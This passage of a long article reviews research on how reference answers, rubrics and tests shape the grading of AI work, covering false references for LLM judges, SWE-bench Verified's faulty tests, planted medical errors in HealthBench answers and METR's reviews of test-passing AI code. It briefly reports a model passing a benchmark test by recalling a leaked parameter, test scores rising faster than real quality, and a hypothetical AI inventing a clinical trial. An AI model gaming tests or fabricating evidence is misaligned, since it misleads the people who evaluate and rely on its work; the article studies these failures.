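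False solutions hurt marking accuracy far more than correct ones helped it. Human markers gave these answers 61.6% of the available marks on average, so giving every answer full marks would produce an error of 0.384. With false solutions, Grok did no better than that, and GPT-5.2's error was only 0.003 lower. On five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero marks to answers that human markers had marked as fully correct, including derivations with clear working.

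False solutions affected rank order much less. The committee's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.849 without a solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with the false one. An evaluator given a false solution marks down correct answers but presumably gives few marks to wrong ones, because a wrong answer seldom happens to match it. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 60%, and a fifth of the solutions are false. If every correct answer to those questions scores zero, the models score 72% and 48%. The better model still ranks first, but it loses 18 percentage points while the other loses 12, and both scores understate how often the models were right.

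Two features of the experiment probably make reference solutions look more useful than they are. First, the human markers worked from the same solutions as the judges, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with the key rather than better assessment of the physics. For example, GPT-3.5's answer about the pool is correct if "total force" means the force of the water alone, so whether it is marked correct depends on the textbook's reading. Second, the answering model is old. Newer models get far more of these questions right, and a correct solution didn't help with correct answers, so supplying one would help less and supplying a false one would do more harm.

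### Judges that disregard the reference

The Durham judges seemed to trust a false solution too much. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite problem in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions with short factual answers from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong answer, either plausible or random. For a question whose correct answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random one was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Each question came with two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the replacement.

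Lee and colleagues counted a judge as right when it accepted the answer that matched its reference, even if that answer was false. This standard makes sense where facts change, because an up-to-date reference may contradict what a model learned in training. It is the opposite of the Durham standard, which rewarded judges for crediting a correct answer despite the reference.

GPT-4o, one of the 13 judges, scored 98.5% on science questions with the true references and 49.8% with random replacements. With plausible replacements, its score fell 22 points. GPT-5 did not lose three or more points on any dataset.

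A score near 50% doesn't mean that GPT-4o was guessing. With a false reference, a judge could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Correct answer | Wrong answer that matches the reference | Score in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference | Reject | Accept | 100% |
| Go by its own knowledge | Accept | Reject | 0% |
| Credit only an answer that fits both | Reject | Reject | 50% |

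Lee and colleagues found the sharpest fall on wrong answers that matched the replacement; judges often rejected these answers. GPT-4o's score therefore fits the last policy best. Some judges also relied on their own knowledge part of the time. Llama-3.3-70B could have scored 36.2% only by accepting more than a quarter of the correct answers even though they contradicted the reference.

These policies largely reconcile the two studies. In Durham, few answers can have matched the false solution, so the experiment mostly tested how judges treat correct answers. A judge would reject those if it followed the reference, but also if it credited only answers that fit both the reference and its own assessment. The marks therefore can't show whether the Durham judges deferred completely to the false solution or withheld credit because they noticed an inconsistency.

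The tasks also differed in how firmly a judge could hold to its own answer. Lee and colleagues found that the loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A model that has seen a science fact thousands of times is strongly inclined to rely on it even when the reference contradicts it. That inclination is probably missing when the answer comes from a multi-step calculation, especially in Durham, where the judges had to return a mark without any written working. The Durham alterations also kept the form of the true solution, which makes them more like the plausible replacements than the random ones.

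Instructions account for some of the difference. The Durham judges were told to mark strictly and by comparison with the solution. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o more forcefully to follow the reference, its loss on one set of general-knowledge questions fell from 37.3 points to 22.5, so wording helps but doesn't eliminate the loss. Asking GPT-4o to reason first had mixed effects. On science questions, its loss shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible replacements but grew from 48.7 to 66.2 with random ones, perhaps because reasoning made it more likely to detect that the reference was absurd.

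Finally, the Durham judges were mostly newer, and GPT-5, the most faithful judge in the other study, came from the same developer as GPT-4o. If later models generally follow references more closely, good references will become more useful and bad ones more harmful. Giving the same judges both correct answers and answers matching a false solution, under both sets of instructions, would show how much each difference contributes, but neither study did this.

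### References for open-ended work

Most work that people ask of AI models has no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether references still help with such work. Eleven open models judged which of two responses was better, on five datasets where people had already picked the better one. Each model saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references.

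| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| The researchers' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt, reference written by the judge itself | 73.3% |
| Earlier prompt, GPT-4o's reference | 74.0% |
| The researchers' own prompt, GPT-4o's reference | 79.1% |

The headline gain of 6.8 points is the difference between the first and last rows. The gain over the researchers' own prompt without a reference is 5.4 points, which is a fairer measure of what the reference adds. Under the earlier prompt, GPT-4o's reference added only 0.7 points more than one the judge had written itself. The reference seems to have helped only when the instructions explained how to use it, such as by checking each response's facts against it.

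One of those instructions tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That is reasonable for users who want short answers, but a response can lose for including a useful point missing from GPT-4o's reference. The judges agreed with one another 81.4% of the time with references, up from 76.6% without them, but a shared reference would increase agreement whether or not it was good.

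These gains came from giving weaker judges references written by a strong model. When the strongest models are being graded, no stronger model is available to write the references. Shi and colleagues report that human-written references also improved GPT-4o's own judging, so experts may be able to write them instead, at a higher price.

A reference can make an evaluator worse at finding errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in news summaries. People had already labelled 320 sentences as wrong and 312 as correct. The model saw each summary alone, with the original article, with a correct summary written by a person, or with both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on the wrong sentences and on the correct ones.

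| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article made it far more discriminating, but adding the reference summary undid most of that gain. Good summaries of the same article leave out different things. If the reference omits the date of an election, the judge reports a correct date as an error, even though the article confirms it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they did not test this.

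The result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, but two repetitions gave nearly the same figures. False accusation rates are high throughout, partly because the researchers counted any complaint the judge made in any of three attempts. On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge was more accurate with a reference. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with relevant background facts and 0.919 with the reference answer. Some of that last gain is automatic, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference.

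References may have helped Shi and colleagues' judges because the tasks were different. A judge comparing two responses can penalize both for making points that are missing from the reference, and may still pick the better one. When the judge has to say whether a particular sentence is wrong, there is no second response to offset the unfair penalty. Likewise, the false solutions in Durham distorted the marks more than the ranking.

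A judge without a reference may also grade against its own guess at the answer. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to guess an answer and grade against it, but the two prompts were also worded differently, so the cause is uncertain.

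### Reference bias in people

Few experiments, if any, have given people a reference solution for judging a current AI model's work and compared them with people who had none. The closest research concerns machine translation, where people who can't read the original often judge a translation by comparing it with a professional's.

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) had 20 people rate the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Each of four groups of five raters had a different professional translation as its reference. The raters scored how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, from 1 to 5. Five more people judged the machine translations directly against the Chinese.

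Fomicheva and Specia had groups of raters score the same machine translations, giving each group a different reference translation. Raters gave "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average of 3.4 when their reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself." Across all the sentences, the groups' average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.197 when they shared a reference and 0.163 when they didn't. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias human judges, and recommended comparing translations with the original text.

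Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed Fomicheva and Specia's data and found no evidence of bias. The original confidence intervals were too narrow because Fomicheva and Specia had taken them from too small a share of the resampled values. Correcting that error alone made the intervals for the two kappas overlap, and they still overlapped after Ma and colleagues also corrected the number of resamples and how they were drawn. The gap between the groups' averages is also weak evidence of bias. Raters who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97 in average ratings, more than the 0.76 between the most severe and most lenient groups, so a few severe raters in one group could have produced the difference. Ma and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with crowdworkers and again found no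 significant bias.

Ma and colleagues make the stronger statistical argument, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a small bias, and they also point out that agreement in the original study was too low to support firm conclusions either way. Fomicheva and Specia had picked the sentences whose similarity to the four references varied most, which should have made any bias easy to see. A strong effect of the reference on human judges therefore seems unlikely in translation, where the raters had good English and could recognise a paraphrase. People may find it harder to recognise an unfamiliar but valid proof.

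### Other valid routes and missing answers

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for grading calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. A language model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, transcribed each student's handwritten work, then graded it using a reference solution and a rubric. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the model's evaluations and found 79.8% fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect.

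Apart from misread handwriting, the incorrect evaluations followed two patterns. The system took too many points off valid methods that the rubric didn't list, and it was too lenient with work that followed the expected steps but contained faulty reasoning. Both mistakes come from rewarding resemblance to the expected solution, and the second is a reason to doubt that a reference will expose flaws. Yu and colleagues do not say how common each pattern was.

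Their remedy was to grade each solution twice, once with a fixed list of steps and once with a flexible rubric that allows for unusual approaches, and to keep the higher score. On the two hardest quizzes in each of two courses, this came closer to the teaching assistants' scores than either rubric did alone. But the system generally graded more harshly than the assistants, by 0.40 points on average, and keeping the higher score can only raise grades, so some of the improvement may come from offsetting that harshness. The rule also helps flawed solutions, because they need to satisfy only one rubric.

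Short factual questions have a similar problem, because lists of accepted answers are often incomplete or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied answers that an existing dataset had labelled by comparing them with such lists. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers without seeing the lists. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked as incorrect were factually correct. Only about 4% of those it marked as correct were wrong.

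So for questions of this kind, a match with the reference is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is fairly weak evidence that it is wrong. Feng and colleagues built a grader on this principle, which normally accepts an answer that matches the reference. For any other answer, it consults a note of relevant facts that a model has compiled from Wikipedia. That model is given only the question, so the answer can't influence the search.

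The table compares this grader with the best judge that saw only the references. Each figure is the average distance from the right score, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with references only | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Grader with references and independent facts | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

The new grader is better on average because it rejects far fewer correct answers, although it also gives more credit to wrong ones. A developer who wants a fair estimate of a model's accuracy should welcome that tradeoff, but one screening answers for dangerous mistakes might not.

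### Tests that reject correct code

When the answer key for a program is a suite of tests, no evaluator is there to notice that something is odd. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for AI coding, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct only if it passes all the tests, which the model never sees.

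OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of bad problems in SWE-bench. Three experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct code.

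In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and passed only one way of writing the fix. In one of these problems, the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. One set of tests came from a change that had fixed three faults, but the description covered only one of them.

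The 59.4% is a share of the problems that a strong model found hard, not of the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so they could have gained only about 3 more points, not the 19 that seemed to remain.

Models could still pass some of these tests if they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's public release notes. A faulty key like this gives models that have seen the original solution an advantage over models that can only solve the problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the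 benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Tests can also pass poor code when their coverage is incomplete. False rejections are easier to find, because they are concentrated among the problems that strong models keep failing. The later auditors knew to look there, whereas the earlier engineers read every problem carefully and still missed many faults.

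### Checks before supplying a reference

A developer first needs to establish whether a good answer has to resemble the reference. To test this, the developer can ask a second expert to do the task independently and have the evaluator mark the result against the reference. If a good answer fails, the evaluator needs something else, such as the source material or a list of facts that any good answer must respect.

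Somebody should also solve a sample of the tasks without seeing the references. If 60 randomly chosen references contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then about 3 divided by the sample size. An error rate just below 5% would be low enough for four of the five Durham judges but not quite for Grok, which had a limit of 4%. For a large collection, it is also worth checking every task that strong models consistently fail, and every task where several of them agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

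Next, the developer should compare the reference with the question. If the reference requires something the question doesn't ask for, like the name of that function, the developer has to add it to the question or remove it from the marking. The reference should also state what else would count as correct. For example, "9.4 yards, accepting anything from 9.3 to 9.5" is a better key than "9.4 yards". If the answer can change over time, the reference needs a date.

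The developer can test the judge by writing a false reference for each of several tasks and showing the judge both a correct answer and a wrong answer that matches the false reference. Twenty or thirty tasks are enough to reveal gross problems. The results will show whether the judge follows the reference, relies on its own knowledge or gives credit to neither answer, and how much harm a bad reference would do.

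The instructions should then specify how to use the reference. For most tasks, the evaluator should treat a mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not as an error in itself. A judge also needs some way to report that the reference looks wrong. The Durham judges could return only a number, so a judge that had spotted a false solution could not have reported it. Evaluators can record a first judgement before they see the reference, which keeps it from shaping what they notice. If an evaluator rejects an answer only because it differs from the reference, a person should read that answer before it counts as a failure.

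## Flaws the rubric did not anticipate

Suppose an AI model writes a briefing on a new drug and invents a clinical trial to support it. The rubric covers structure, clarity and side effects but not invented evidence, and the briefing gets full marks. The evaluator might doubt that the trial exists but have nowhere to record the doubt, or might concentrate so hard on the listed items that he or she never questions the trial.

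Evaluators may notice a flaw the rubric did not anticipate but have nowhere to record it, or they may miss it entirely. A comment box or an extra criterion can let them record a flaw they already see. A comment box doesn't help them notice one they have missed, and a longer list of criteria might leave them even less attention for anything the rubric doesn't list.

### Telling an unrecorded flaw from an unnoticed one

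Researchers can't tell from the score which failure occurred. To find out, they need to compare similar evaluators with and without the rubric, on work that contains flaws the rubric doesn't cover. The same people can take part in both conditions if they judge different work each time, since they would remember a flaw they had already found. All evaluators must also be free to comment on anything. The table gives invented results for 100 evaluators in each condition.

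| | No rubric | Rubric, flaw unrecorded | Rubric, flaw unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the invented trial in a comment | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Lower the score because of it | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Only the comments distinguish the last two columns. The condition without a rubric matters just as much, because 60 evaluators missed the trial there too, and a rubric can't have caused those misses. The REFLECT benchmark compared judges with and without rubrics, but nearly all of its planted errors fell under the rubric's own headings.

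An LLM judge that receives one criterion at a time, as in HealthBench, might have to decide only whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. It has no reason to check the dose of aspirin in the next sentence, and if that dose were wrong, its verdict would be the same whether or not it had noticed the error.

### Clinical errors planted in AI answers

The main experiment by Farrow and colleagues provides the most thorough evidence on unrecorded flaws. They listed 13 types of clinical error that earlier research had found in language models' medical answers, and revised the list after consulting a panel of clinicians. OpenAI's o3 model then answered questions from three medical benchmarks. For each answer, two other models independently identified which types of error it could contain. For example, an answer that mentions no drugs can't have a wrong dose.

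Where the two agreed, another model introduced the error by changing a small part of the answer. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" became "aspirin", which can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children. A program checked that each change stayed within set limits, and a different model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally.

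The model that planted the errors did not use the rubrics. In an earlier test of medical rubrics, the planted errors contradicted the rubric being tested, so the test could show only that a rubric catches errors it already covers.

Twelve reviewers, among them five doctors and four medical students, then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers independently judged whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and 80% of their verdicts were yes. They were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds and advice to wait when care was urgent, but more divided about invented evidence. One altered answer credited a correct figure about hair transplants to a study that didn't exist. A doctor thought this might make a patient more likely to consent to surgery, while a physiotherapist thought the rest of the answer explained the risks well enough for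 an informed decision.

Farrow and colleagues scored the original and altered answers with each benchmark's rubrics and usual LLM judge. LiveMedBench, the third benchmark, consists of real clinical cases collected from the internet.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
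| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a general measure of how well scores separate two classes. Paired AUROC is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, plus half the share of ties. For HealthBench, that is 0.311 + 0.577/2, or about 0.60. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1, while one that always produced ties or picked winners by coin toss would get 0.5.

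Even 0.599 may make the rubrics look better than they are. When Farrow and colleagues had the same judge regrade the HealthBench answers on another day, the result changed for about 13% of the pairs, so some of the wins and losses are noise. If noise favours each side equally and explains all the cases in which the altered answer won, then about 11 of the original answers' 31 percentage points of wins are also noise. The rubrics would then have detected the planted error in only about one pair in five.

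Paired AUROC also ignores the size of the difference between the two scores. If the original scores 0.71 and a version with a fatal dose scores 0.70, the pair counts as a full win, though nobody who saw only the 0.70 would suspect a problem.

### Errors that a rubric writer can foresee

The HealthBench rubrics were much better at catching some errors than others. For the third column of the table, Farrow and colleagues used three language models to label whether any question-specific criterion concerned the altered content. The table leaves out failure to ask for necessary information, which had only six pairs.

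| Type of error | Clinicians' verdicts that it could change care | Errors with no relevant specific criterion | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Unsupported treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Urgent care advised unnecessarily | 72% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Missing step or safeguard | 94% | 35% | 0.615 |
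| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralised conclusion | 67% | 64% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Unwarranted confidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |

The ties can't be explained by the errors being trivial. Every clinician who judged a wrong dose or threshold thought it could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics barely distinguished these answers from the originals.

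The errors at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom mostly in how easily a physician could foresee them. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain knows that a good answer must tell the user to go to hospital, but can't know which drugs a model will mention. An answer that names six drugs, each with a dose, a frequency and a daily maximum, contains 18 numbers that could be wrong, and another model's answer might name six different drugs. A rubric that listed the correct numbers for every drug a model might name would be mostly irrelevant to any particular answer.

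Specific criteria did help where they existed. Farrow and colleagues measured a paired AUROC of 0.609 for specific criteria about the altered content and 0.541 for the generic criteria that HealthBench shares across questions. Specific criteria unrelated to the error scored 0.508, close to chance. The generic criteria did almost as well as the relevant specific ones for unsupported treatments, but no better than chance for doses, thresholds and missing steps.

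Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on these rubrics. That seems right, but 0.609 is a poor result for criteria that supposedly concern the error. One reason is that the labelling was generous. A criterion counted as relevant to a wrong dose if it mentioned the drug, so "recommends paracetamol" could count even though an answer recommending ten times the safe amount would meet it. True coverage was probably lower than reported in the table.

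Some errors that seem to come from gaps in the rubric are also partly due to the judge failing to detect flaws. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge raised paired AUROC from 0.608 to 0.656 with the same rubrics. For unsupported extra diagnoses, it rose from 0.512 to 0.780, though there were only 41 such pairs.

Longer rubrics did not solve the problem. On HealthBench questions, paired AUROC was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics, 0.638 for medium-length ones and 0.597 for the longest, which had between 16 and 31 criteria. Extra criteria reduced the number of ties, but in some cases they did so by scoring the altered answer higher.

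A rubric may also give too little weight to falsehoods that the judge can recognise. Farrow and colleagues' smaller experiment, with 490 pairs of true and false answers, hints at this. GPT-4.1 reached a paired AUROC of 0.794 with a fixed list of 12 criteria that explicitly included medical accuracy, but only 0.669 with criteria that another model had written for each question as general principles. Since the judge and the answers were the same, GPT-4.1 must have been able to recognise many of the false answers that it failed to mark down with the second set of criteria.

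### Adding criteria for types of error

Nobody can list every possible error, so an obvious remedy is to write criteria for types of error. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 descriptions into a criterion with a 7-point penalty and had GPT-4.1 apply the criteria to the HealthBench answers.

Under the intended criteria, the judge caught 91% of the planted cases of invented evidence and 86% of those of unnecessary urgent care. It caught only 62% of unsupported treatments, 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of missing steps. These figures somewhat understate how many errors it detected, because it often marked an error under the wrong criterion. Of the answers with a wrong diagnosis, for example, 27% triggered the intended criterion and 47% triggered at least one of the others.

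A criterion that penalises "the wrong dosage" covers every dose in every answer, but it relies on the judge to know the right dose. The rubric's writer has to choose between a general criterion like this and a specific one, which supplies the fact but covers only one case.

On the 500 original answers, every criterion but one had a false alarm rate below 2%. The exception, failing to ask for information, was triggered about 45% of the time, which makes it useless. But Farrow and colleagues found many more false alarms when they looked closely at invented evidence, where the judge had seemed to be doing best. They replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated, in one case because 2026 was "in the future". With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong about 8 out of 10.

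The judge treated nearly any study it was shown as an invention, so it was hardly detecting fabrication. Its low rate of false alarms on the original answers probably means that few of them cited a particular study. A developer who adopted this criterion because of the 91% figure would penalise models for citing real research.

### Checking claims by search

Searching for evidence can supply facts missing from both the rubric and the judge. Farrow and colleagues built a simple version of the existing Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. In their version, GPT-4.1 splits an answer into separate claims, turns each one into a Google query and checks whether the results support it.

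The system was tested on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score despite a planted error. The test excluded errors of omission, because a search can't check a missing claim. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it detected about 78% of the errors overall. It did particularly well on invented evidence, wrong doses and extra diagnoses.

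But it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that these answers were free of errors, so some of the flags may be correct. If they were all false alarms, and one answer in ten contained a serious error, then a reviewer of 100 answers would receive about 58 flagged ones, including 8 with a serious error. That might be acceptable for medical advice that a clinician will read anyway. It would be unacceptable as an automatic penalty, because more than half of the sound answers would lose points.

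Better sources might reduce the false alarms. Farrow and colleagues suggest searching a collection of clinical literature instead of the open web, but they did not test this because of the cost.

All of these results are about which errors affect the scores. Farrow and colleagues never had the same judges look for the planted errors without a rubric, so the experiment can't show that a rubric distracted a judge from an error it would otherwise have caught. The best evidence on distraction comes from research on people.

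### Hints and checklists in code review

Before a change enters a shared program, another programmer usually reads it for mistakes, which is called code review. Researchers have tested what happens when they direct the reviewer's attention.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to each review one of two short programs. Each program contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half of the developers, chosen at random, saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers tested whether these developers would find the other bug of that type more often and the bug of the other type less often.

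In the first program, the comment was about a crash that occurs when a function receives an empty value, which reviewers seldom check for. In the second, it was about a wrong result for an unusual input, which they usually check for.

| | Saw the comment | No comment |
|---|---|---|
| First program: second bug of the same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First program: bug of the other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
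| Second program: second bug of the same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second program: bug of the other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The hint made reviewers much more likely to find the bug that they normally forget. The other three differences were not statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work as helpful reminders and do not stop reviewers from finding other bugs.

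The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is too strong. In both programs, reviewers who saw the comment found the other type of bug less often, by 15 percentage points in one and 5 in the other. The pooled rates were 63% with the comment and 71% without it. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 11. The experiment is therefore compatible with no distraction at all, and also with a loss large enough to matter when designing an evaluation.

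It also differs from using a rubric because a single comment is much shorter than a list of 25 criteria, and the developers had instructions to find as many bugs as possible. Evaluators who believe their job is to fill in a form may behave differently.

Checklists are similar to rubrics. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly assigned each developer to one of four sets of instructions.

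| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling people to think about security raised the detection rate for the two flaws combined from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half. Braz and colleagues report that it made people eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

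The study detected no benefit from either checklist, although both contained an item for each flaw. Many of the developers who missed the weak password protection despite having a checklist said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. Directing reviewers to a topic helps only if they can recognise the flaw. The judge that had a criterion about wrong doses, but no knowledge of the correct ones, had a similar problem.

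Braz and colleagues planted only security flaws and removed other problems from the code during their pilot runs, so their experiment can't show whether developers who concentrated on security missed more flaws of other kinds. But when developers who had received no security instructions were asked why they had missed the planted flaws, several said they had been thinking about other things, and one had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Reviewers without a list still have habits about what to look for. Removing a rubric therefore replaces its author's blind spots with the evaluator's, which may be worse.

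### Radiologists and the gorilla

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known medical example, which the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked radiologists to search sets of chest scans for signs of lung cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to one set, and most of the radiologists missed it.

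Expertise may make this worse. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked people to compare prints. Professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen do not regard this as a fault, since the gorilla had little bearing on the match and experts have learned to filter out what doesn't matter.

That defence works for missing a gorilla, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator of AI work. An invented trial matters a great deal even if no criterion mentions it, and the evaluator has to notice it before deciding whether it is relevant.

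These experiments show that people searching for one thing can miss something else that seems obvious. They don't measure how much a rubric adds to the problem. Drew and colleagues gave all their radiologists the same task, so no group had broader instructions, and Robson and Tangen compared experts with novices. A rubric also restricts attention much less than a search for small nodules does, because someone who must judge accuracy, sourcing and completeness has to read the whole answer with some care.

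The review also found that radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others. This may be closer to ordinary grading, where an evaluator who has caught one mistake listed in the rubric might relax and miss a worse one later in the model's work.

Research on people makes it plausible that guidance distracts evaluators from flaws it doesn't mention, but doesn't show by how much. The effect of guidance on the flaws it names is much better established. If an evaluator would otherwise overlook a common and serious flaw, a prompt about that flaw is probably worth some risk of missing others.

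### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Automated tests are an extreme case of guided evaluation because they check only what they were written to check. Someone has to read the code to find out what they miss.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). On average, the agent passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its contributions in full and judged that none was good enough to merge (add to the project) without changes.

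The contrast between 38% and zero is less dramatic than it looks, because only 4 of the 15 contributions had passed the tests. All four included too few new tests, three had inadequate documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one implemented the core of the task incorrectly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, on tasks that had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours. Perhaps a third of the work therefore remained after the tests were passed, though this is a rough estimate from four cases.

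The reviewers also used a rubric, with five headings for problems. The last was for any other fault in the code that would probably prevent a merge. Two of the four contributions that passed the tests had a problem of this kind, which the reviewers would have had nowhere to record without that heading.

A larger study followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) This time four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI contributions to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The contributions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

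The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI contributions that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

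Some of the rejections were for code that was verbose or ignored a project's conventions. Tests of a program's behaviour aren't meant to catch that, and a user who only needs working code might not care. In more serious cases, the change broke other parts of the program or didn't properly solve the problem. The tests should have caught these failures but didn't cover them.

The gap is hard to generalize to current models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The models are also more than a year old. Test scores seemed to be rising faster than the maintainers' approval, as one would expect if developers were training models to pass tests, but the evidence for this difference in growth is weak. It was smaller and not statistically significant when METR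 counted only the models that had been the best available on release.

METR assumed that any contribution that failed the tests deserved to fail. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 such contributions covering 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct code, but it examined only problems that a strong model had struggled with, so both results can be right.

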